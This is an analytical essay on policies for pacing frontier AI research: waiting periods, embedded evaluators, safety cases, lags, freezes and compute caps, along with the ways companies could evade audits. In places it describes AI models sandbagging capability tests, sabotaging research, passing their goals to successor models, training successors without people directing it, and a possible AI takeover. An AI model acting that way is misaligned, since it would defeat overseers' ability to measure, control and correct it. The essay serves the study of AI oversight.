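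Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both descriptions can be correct, since a six-week delay may make a company fall behind its competitors while barely changing when someone builds a dangerous model. The delay was also meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve the model's alignment. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

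### Assessments, evaluators and the power to block

Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply to every new frontier model, whether or not it is safe, while his other proposals depend on the results of examining the model.

He would require a company to assess the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or use one internally. The assessment would cover the model's alignment, the company's ability to monitor it and the security of its parameters. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would also test the model. This would move the first check from release to the start of training, long before anyone could use the model as a research agent.

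Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. They could also watch how staff and agents work, which they could not learn by testing the finished model. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 were an early example, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative. A law could at least let evaluators report such evidence to a regulator.

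Amodei would also let the government block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable. He wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can eliminate disputed judgments, because the science of measuring AI risk is too immature. He still prefers giving the government this power to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

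The AI Futures Project's earlier *How to pace the US frontier* sketches a numerical standard. Several outside assessors, each with the same access as an employee, would estimate the chance that a company's work will lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average the estimates and hold each company below a limit. In an illustrative calculation for three companies, the limit is about 1% a month, which the group calls enormously high. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight-hours. Engineers can check aircraft failure rates against decades of flights, but no comparable record exists for AI takeovers. By December, the group was arguing that pacing based on such safety judgments was the wrong approach for now. Some of its members prefer a cap on the compute that companies use for capabilities research.

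An older set of proposals tries to make internal research safer without slowing it. Clymer, Duan and colleagues, in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (April 2025), recommended four safeguards for companies whose agents do much of their research:

1. Staff should still understand the safety-critical details of how the company trains and tests its models.
2. The company should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its compute, for example by starting unauthorized training runs.
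3. The company should quickly tell its government about any potentially catastrophic risk.
4. Security should be strong enough to stop insiders and outsiders from stealing critical software.

The first is probably the hardest to meet, because agents can produce changes faster than anyone can read them. The second would also help enforce a waiting period, because a company that can detect an unauthorized training run can probably also detect a restricted model doing research.

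### Who has called for restraint

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by AI company employees, asked for tools to pace AI development, not for a pause, and left the choice of pace to others. The AI Futures Project published its proposals about a week later, partly because the statement had not specified a pace.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No major developer paused. In October 2025 the institute organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so.

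According to Parekh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented and officials in Washington called the idea a hoax. Endorsing the idea in principle commits a company to very little. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, observes that no one has settled what "pacing" means in practice, so opponents can attack plans that nobody proposed and supporters can promise benefits that no actual rule would deliver. The 14-day wait is at least specific enough for both sides to debate.

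### Would rivals gain?

The most common objection is that a company or country that waits will fall behind one that does not. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Months earlier, the critic Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, because he thought Musk would never join one.

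A law that applied to every US company would solve this problem within the country, since all of them would wait equally long, but it would not bind China. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The longest modelled delay from his waiting period is about five months, so the United States could in principle stay ahead, though the delay might use up most of a six-month lead.

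In the Forethought report *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) replies that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than a few months of research. As AI does more of the research, compute increasingly determines how many researchers a country has, so the leader in compute could recover quickly from a slow period. This argument fits the feedback loop, in which the number of agents depends on chips. It fits less well if China pools its chips while American companies compete with one another, a possibility Parrack considers.

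Slower AI progress in the United States might also slow China's. The AI Futures Project points out that Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and may steal American methods, so they would have weaker models and algorithms to copy. This effect probably shrinks as Chinese companies get better at their own research. Amodei would combine pacing with tighter controls on chip exports, which would protect the advantage that Parrack relies on.

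### Would safety research slow down too?

Safety researchers also want the best available agents, so a waiting period that kept those agents from all research could delay the safety work the extra time was meant for. Anthropic's version avoids this by exempting safety and security work. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to safety, and more than 100 others are now moving.

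The exemption brings back the problem of telling safety research from capabilities research, since an interpretability tool can also make training cheaper. The AI Futures Project would like exemptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), Anna Wang suggests that companies use a new model internally only for safety testing until a minimum period has passed. She expects the necessary period to grow because some problems take time to appear, such as those that arise when many agents work together or when a model keeps memories over a long task. Fourteen days would be too short to observe a model through a month-long task.

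### Could anyone tell whether a company was waiting?

A single employee could break a company's waiting period by giving the new model a research task, even if the company bought no chips and started no large training run.

Under Wang's proposal, a developer would first calculate a hash of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the parameters, and file it with an auditor. The waiting period would start on the filing date. This matters because developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If the waiting period started with the first checkpoint, a company could spend most of it finishing training. If it started with the last one, the company could use an almost finished version and claim that training had not ended.

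One proposal would make companies wait before using a new model internally. The wait would start at 10 days, and legislators could raise it to 90. The rule would cover a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Developers could keep training a checkpoint during the wait, because a ban on training would give them a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, an auditor could let the company use one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

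The hash identifies the restricted model but does not show where it is running. In his post on compute disclosures, Lifland argues that auditors would have to account for all of a company's compute, because the company could run the model on chips they did not know about. Auditors would also have to distinguish internal use from work for customers. A company could get around the restriction by having an outside contractor use the released version of its new model for research and send back the results, or by using a competitor's new model. The simplest remedy would be to bar the contractor and the competitor's customers from doing capabilities research with those models during the wait, but this would extend monitoring to much of the AI industry.

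Large violations would be easier to detect. A developer would gain little from a few secret queries. It would need to run thousands of agents to get most of the benefit, and that would involve more chips, logs and staff for embedded evaluators and whistleblowers to notice. These checks would do little to catch an undeclared company, which is one reason a domestic waiting period is simpler to enforce than a global one.

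### The complaint that these steps are too weak

Many of the sharpest critics want stronger limits. Gould and Bostock compare the modelled delay from a 60-day wait, about four months, with Amodei's own goal of an extra year or two, which he had written might greatly reduce the risk. Lifland calls the wait a good first step and would make it longer.

The AI Futures Project's earlier plan would let companies do AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would probably get each model before the developer's own researchers could use it, which reverses the current order and gives society time to react. The rule would have the most effect if progress accelerated sharply, so people who doubt that it will should have less reason to object. The wait would do more harm if those people underestimate how much companies would lose without good coding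 agents, because even ordinary engineering at an AI company often improves the next model.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Romeo Dean (2026) would ideally combine a cap on research compute, which slows progress immediately, with a wait before deployment, which has more effect later. Lifland also thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary, because developers need many years to learn how to align superintelligence, far longer than the American lead. He disagrees with Amodei, who seems to assume that the United States can make the risk very small without help.

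Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, roughly estimates that the 14-day promise would add 84 days before rapid self-improvement becomes impossible to stop. He assumes that six generations of Claude come between the start of rapid self-improvement and that point, and that no progress happens during the waits, and he calls both assumptions optimistic. In Gould and Bostock's model, where research continues on older systems, the delay is less than half as long.

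Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" even if other companies copy them. But he agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies that comply with it should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) questioned whether the delay was a real sacrifice, asking if Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs and would spend the time on post-training. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a public deception. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish what they saw.

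Häggström wants Anthropic to stop alone if necessary and use its decision to warn the world. Another commenter under the same post explained why the company might refuse. If its leaders put the chance of advanced AI going well at 80% when they build it first and 60% when a competitor does, they would expect stopping alone to make the outcome worse. These numbers are invented, and a company is likely to overestimate its own trustworthiness. The calculation also assumes that competitors would continue as before, whereas people who favor a unilateral stop hope it would persuade governments to restrain everyone.

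## Should limits fall on what agents can do, what they are used for, or the compute they get?

A waiting period restricts what a company may do with a model it has already built. A government could also try to stop companies from building models that can do AI research at all, or let them use any model but limit the chips they use for research. These limits on activity, capability and compute differ in how well they work when software improves quickly, what an outsider can check, how a company could cheat, and how they affect safety research.

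### Keeping models unable to do AI research

Only a limit on what agents can do still works after someone steals a model. If no model can do AI research, a thief gains no researchers, hidden clusters can run only weak agents, and authorities can go back to watching a few thousand skilled people. Scher includes preventing the development of models that can do AI research among his 28 mechanisms, although it would prevent violations rather than detect them. One version would limit code to 5% of a model's training data and cap its score on AI research benchmarks.

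An inspector with access to the training data could measure what share of it is code, but a small share can still be a lot of code. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, 5% is 750 billion, far more than any programmer reads in a lifetime. A developer could also add code later by fine-tuning, which usually takes 1% of the main run's compute. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, that is about a week on sixteen H100s, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would not monitor a cluster that small. It is unclear how much of a missing skill a week of fine-tuning could restore.

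The maximum benchmark score is supposed to catch such models, but a test can't prove that a model lacks an ability. If a model has a chance p of solving each research task in a test, its chance of failing all 300 tasks is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is still about 5% when p is 1%. Testers who see 300 failures therefore can't rule out a success rate of 1%. A model with that rate would succeed about 100 times in 10,000 attempts, and on problems that a program can score, like the NanoGPT speedrun, a developer could keep only the successes.

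The result also applies only to the model as the testers ran it. Better tools, more time or a little more training might let it complete tasks it failed. The model might also underperform on purpose, or its developer might have trained it to. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the model on research tasks, which should bring out a hidden skill, and by having AI systems review the company's research for signs of such training. These checks would make a false result less likely but would not rule one out.

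A strict ceiling would also deprive the public of a lot of useful work, because a model that can write a training script can also write accounting software or fix a security flaw. Governments could try to limit only research judgment. Customers would keep their coding assistants under such a rule, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering but failed at choosing ideas. But tests of judgment take days and need experts to grade them, and agents with poor judgment already speed up research by doing the engineering.

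Better software makes the ceiling harder to enforce. If a model capable of research takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and training efficiency triples every year, it will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which many more groups could afford. The ceiling also limits only how capable each agent is, so a company could run more and more agents just below it as inference gets cheaper.

### Thresholds that depend on safety

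Amodei prefers conditional limits on capability to a cap on research compute. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he favors "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a similar "if-then" rule. Regulators would work out which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, incentives would push it to shift compute and staff toward safety research, defenses for society or new applications.

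Someone has to decide whether safety has kept up. In the usual proposal, the company writes a safety case, a detailed argument that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company has to stop until it addresses their concerns.

The AI Futures Project made a good case for this approach in August 2026, calling a limit on assessed risk its best guess at the ideal system. A cap that holds research to a constant share of compute gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but time is worth more later, when the risk is higher and stronger models can help with alignment. Judging risk directly would also reward companies for safer but more expensive designs, such as models that reason only in ways people can read. And if a company caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, the right response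 would be to withdraw that model until the company had good safeguards. A general slowdown would not require that withdrawal.

By November the group's blog had published an opposing argument, Westover's (2026) *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Westover imagines a magic box that always correctly predicts whether using a model in a certain way would directly cause harm. He argues that blocking only the harmful uses would be a mistake even with such a box. A company that stopped just short of a dangerous model would still have most of the recipe for one, and AI companies' security is not good enough to stop a state from stealing it. He compares the plan to driving toward a cliff and braking near the edge, which works only if the brakes are as good as the driver thinks.

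Westover says that researchers do not know, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects auditors under commercial pressure to approve models on weak grounds, so that companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval." Vague standards would also let a government favor some companies over others. Companies would have a reason to avoid releasing models or testing them for dangerous skills, since a bad result could stop their work. The public would then know less about what AI can do. He also thinks rivals would find a promise to stop later less convincing than stopping now.

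The argument about missing science is the strongest of these. Pistillo and colleagues reported that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that developers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, and a safety case built on such tests would be worth little. But the alternatives also involve arbitrary numbers. Westover suggests limiting spending on research compute to nothing, or to 10% of a company's compute spending at the end of 2026, while others on the same blog have proposed 5% and 15%, with no science to choose between them. Still, a cap set at the wrong level makes the delay too long or too short, whereas a wrongly approved safety case puts a dangerous model into use. Westover concedes that safety cases could also be wrongly rejected, holding a country back while a rival builds powerful AI.

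### Limits on what agents may do

A limit on activity restricts the research itself. The same model can still diagnose diseases, write software for customers and help safety researchers, so the public loses much less than it would under a ceiling on ability. Waiting periods are the mildest version. Lifland and Dean also describe a longer "lag", which lets companies use a model for AI research only once it is a set number of months old, and a "freeze", which permanently bars them from using models above a chosen level of ability for that research.

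In the AI Futures Project's modelling, progress was faster under a nine-month lag than under strict compute limits while models were weak, and slower once they were strong. The lag also delays when agents become capable enough to sabotage research or give the next model their own goals. A freeze stops research agents from improving, but a company could still run more of them every year as inference got cheaper.

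Limits on what agents can do depend on definitions, which raise the difficulties of the five cases above, and on being able to see what happens inside the company. For example, an agent might speed up the code that serves customers, and an engineer might then copy the change into the training software. The agent's work would not have looked like AI research at the time.

Lifland argues that a lag needs the same accounting as a cap on compute, because a company could run a restricted model on hidden chips. That accounting requires people inside the company. As a precedent, Scher cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

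Lifland and Dean's "uniform" lag applies inside and outside the company, so it would also stop a contractor from doing the research with the released model. The drawback is that customers could no longer use the newest models for AI research either.

### Capping the compute that research may use

Agents and their experiments both run on chips, so a cap on the compute for both slows research whether or not extra agents can make up for scarce experiments. If they can, the cap slows research by limiting the agents, and if they can't, by limiting the experiments. Unlike a cap on all of a company's chips, this cap lets the company keep selling its models.

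There is a lot of research compute to limit. Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and by one estimate less than a third of that went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

The most detailed plan comes from two members of the AI Futures Project, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. It works in four steps:

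1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log also records the code, the data and any agent that started the job.
2. AI classifiers and people sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. A job with any benefit to capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. This covers the agents' inference, experiments, data filtering and training runs.
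3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work, drawn at random in proportion to their compute.
4. An independent auditor verifies the report.

Dean and Larsen want the reports to carry legal liability as soon as possible, for example as part of a company's financial disclosures. Their example shows how a company might divide its compute before and after a shift away from capabilities research:

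| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that the company also trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

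The feedback formula shows why a cap like this delays an explosion without preventing one. If agents do nearly all the research, and the number of agents and experiments is proportional to the chips available, then

growth rate of S ∝ c × S^(1 − 1/r)

where S is the level of software, r is the returns to research and c is the share of chips that go to research. The exponent does not contain c. If r is above 1, progress still accelerates, only on a longer timetable. Cutting c from 66% to 15% makes every doubling of software take 4.4 times as long. In the earlier example with r = 1.2, a thousandfold gain would take about 28 months instead of 6.3.

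That calculation holds the number of chips constant. If a company's fleet grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's supply, 15% of it would be as many chips as 66% of the original fleet after about 15 months. A government that wanted a lasting slowdown would have to cap the number of chips used for research, as Westover's limit based on 2026 spending roughly does, or cap the whole fleet as well as the share used for research.

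### What auditors could miss

Counting chip-hours is easier than judging a model's abilities, but sorting them by purpose still requires definitions. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be easy to enforce. They add exemptions because they want companies to spend the remaining compute on safety and outsiders to have access to the models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than count capabilities work as harmless. They also ignore activities that use very little compute, arguing that a cap on chip-hours does not need to classify them. That is an advantage over an activity ban, though Barnett's finding that half of 36 innovations took no more than eight H100s suggests that some work that uses little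 compute matters a great deal.

The random sample would catch large-scale mislabeling fairly quickly. If a fraction f of the supposedly harmless compute is capabilities work, the chance that at least one of 30 sampled projects reveals it is 1 − (1 − f)³⁰. This chance is 96% when f is 10%, but only 45% when f is 2%. Over six reports, the chance for 2% rises to 97%. These figures assume that a reader would recognize capabilities work from the project description, but a company that wanted to cheat would write the description to hide it.

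Dean and Larsen say that their basic method would not withstand serious attempts at cheating. They worry most that a company would label capabilities work as something else or use chips outside the company. A company could also hide its own research behind the account of a customer whose contract forbids keeping prompts, because the log would not include transcripts of that work. Dean and Larsen think auditors could hold the total error to about 6% with extra measures.

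The AI Futures Project's August proposal would instead set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy data generated by outside AI systems. Even a rule that sent all compute to customers would leave gaps, because a company could generate training data before the rule took effect, and its staff could keep making inference more efficient.

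### One company under each limit

Suppose a company is permitted 100,000 H100-equivalents and divides them as in the "before" column above, so 66,000 serve capabilities research in some way. It has just trained a model that can do most AI research and would double the company's pace of progress. The pace before the new model counts as 1.

Under a ceiling on ability, the company should not have trained the model. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so the company finds out only by testing the trained model. It can then delete the model, though it can't prove that it has deleted every copy. Or it can keep the parameters and promise not to use them, which turns the capability limit into an activity limit. Research continues at a pace of 1 with the older model.

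Under a 60-day wait, the pace stays at 1 for 60 days and then rises to 2. Under a freeze, it stays near 1, apart from any gains the company makes by running its older agents more efficiently.

A 15% cap leaves 15,000 chips for capabilities research, and the company may use the new model on all of them. If agents do nearly all the work, the pace falls to 2 / 4.4, or about 0.45. If people still supply the labor, Greenblatt's formula gives compute a weight of 0.45, so the pace falls only to 2 / 4.4^0.45, or about 1. The cap therefore slows research more as automation advances.

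| | Ceiling on ability | Wait or freeze | 15% cap on research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace at first | 1 | 1, rising to 2 if the wait ends | 0.45–1 |
| After software becomes 10× as efficient | 10× as many agents, none above the ceiling | 10× as many older agents under a freeze | As much research as 150,000 chips could do before |
| What an auditor checks | Training data and test scores | Which model did which work | Chip-hours and their purpose |
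| Easiest way to cheat | Underperform on tests, or fine-tune later | Run the new model on unlisted chips | Relabel research, or do it elsewhere |
| Models available for safety research | Only those below the ceiling | The new one, if the rule exempts safety | The new one |

The second row is a problem for all three limits. After a tenfold gain in software, the capped company does more than twice as much research on 15,000 chips as it once did on 66,000. It is still far behind an uncapped rival with the same software, which could do as much research as 660,000 chips could before the gain.

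Stricter limits need more accurate auditing, because the same error can hide more cheating relative to the limit. If Dean and Larsen's 6% error means 6% of all the company's compute, auditors could miss 6,000 chips. A company under the 15% cap could then use 21,000 chips instead of 15,000, which is 40% more research than allowed. Under a 5% share, the same error would more than double the research. Under a freeze, those 6,000 chips could run thousands of agents on the forbidden model, when none are permitted.

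### Where the compute for safety research comes from

Limiting what agents can do hurts safety research most directly, because researchers would have only weaker models to study and to help them. Limits on use or compute can leave the new model available for safety work, but then someone has to check that the work is about safety.

The AI Futures Project would solve this by counting research toward a company's safety share only if the company published the results and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that passed off capabilities research as safety research would then pay for all the compute but share the benefit with all its competitors. But companies might keep their newest models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid giving them away. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5%, small enough that it would not matter much if all of it went to capabilities,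 and raise it if the arrangement worked.

It is also unclear whether slowing capabilities research is the best way to free up compute for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capabilities, safety and customers. A regulator limits how much service customers lose and how late each new ability can arrive. In the main case, a company at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety research early lowers that to 51% without delaying any new ability. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by only about one more percentage point. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the same shift from customers to safety lowers it to 14%.

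These results depend on how strongly safety compute reduces risk, which nobody has measured, and on the regulator's limits on lost service and delay. Still, if Gan is even roughly right, a cap would do more good if more of the freed chips went to safety than in Dean and Larsen's example, where customers' share of compute rises by about 30 percentage points and other research, including safety, gains only 7. Gan also finds that taking the compute from capabilities research becomes worthwhile when customers would gain little from finishing the transition to advanced AI sooner.

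### Limits that cover each other's gaps

Lifland and Dean rate compute caps about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better, and say they may well change their minds. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger prefers blocking internal use. Lifland and Dean would ideally combine the two kinds of limit, and the example shows why. With both a 15% cap and a ban on using the new model for research, the company's pace falls to between 0.23 and 0.5. If it secretly uses the new model on its 15,000 chips, its pace rises only to 0.45–1, the same as under the cap alone. If it hides 6,000 extra chips but obeys the ban, it gains at most 40%. It would have to break both rules on a large scale to return to full speed. Most of the enforcement work serves both rules, since one log of every job records both the chips and the model.

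A compute cap does not require anyone to understand what the agents are doing with their 15,000 chips, and an agent could train its own successor without exceeding the cap. A lag would only delay this. Embedded evaluators and a rule against training runs that no person directs would have to address that risk.

Capability tests are more useful alongside a cap than as the only limit. The AI Futures Project proposes measuring models regularly, partly with private benchmarks, and adjusting the compute shares accordingly. If a test missed a dangerous ability, the company would still be under the existing cap. This would give Amodei part of what he wants, since the rules would respond to what models can do, while avoiding the problem Westover raises of slowing down only at the edge of danger. Tests could also expose cheating. Scher's list includes evaluating models for unexplained gains in ability,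 and a company would need to explain why its models had improved much faster than its declared research compute could account for.

A cap and a lag do nothing about a stolen model, because thieves would not report their activity. A limit on ability would solve that problem only if governments adopted it before anyone trained the model. Once the model exists, protection depends on security. Westover's interim plan therefore combines limits on research with an effort to secure American companies against attacks by states.

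The combination also covers only companies that auditors can enter. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors and ordinary law enforcement would be enough within the United States, but rival governments would need technical proof of what each other's chips were doing. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a blogger's survey of the field, reports that the tools for this are not ready. Without them, governments that agreed to pause training would probably have to switch off data centers and check on each other with inspectors and satellites.

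Shutting down data centers would at least make a violation visible. A cap on research compute leaves the chips running, and a company can reassign them quickly. The company in the example could move 51,000 chips back to research on the day such a cap ended. The AI Futures Project calls such unused capacity "dry tinder" and warns that it could cause a very fast takeoff when an international agreement breaks down.
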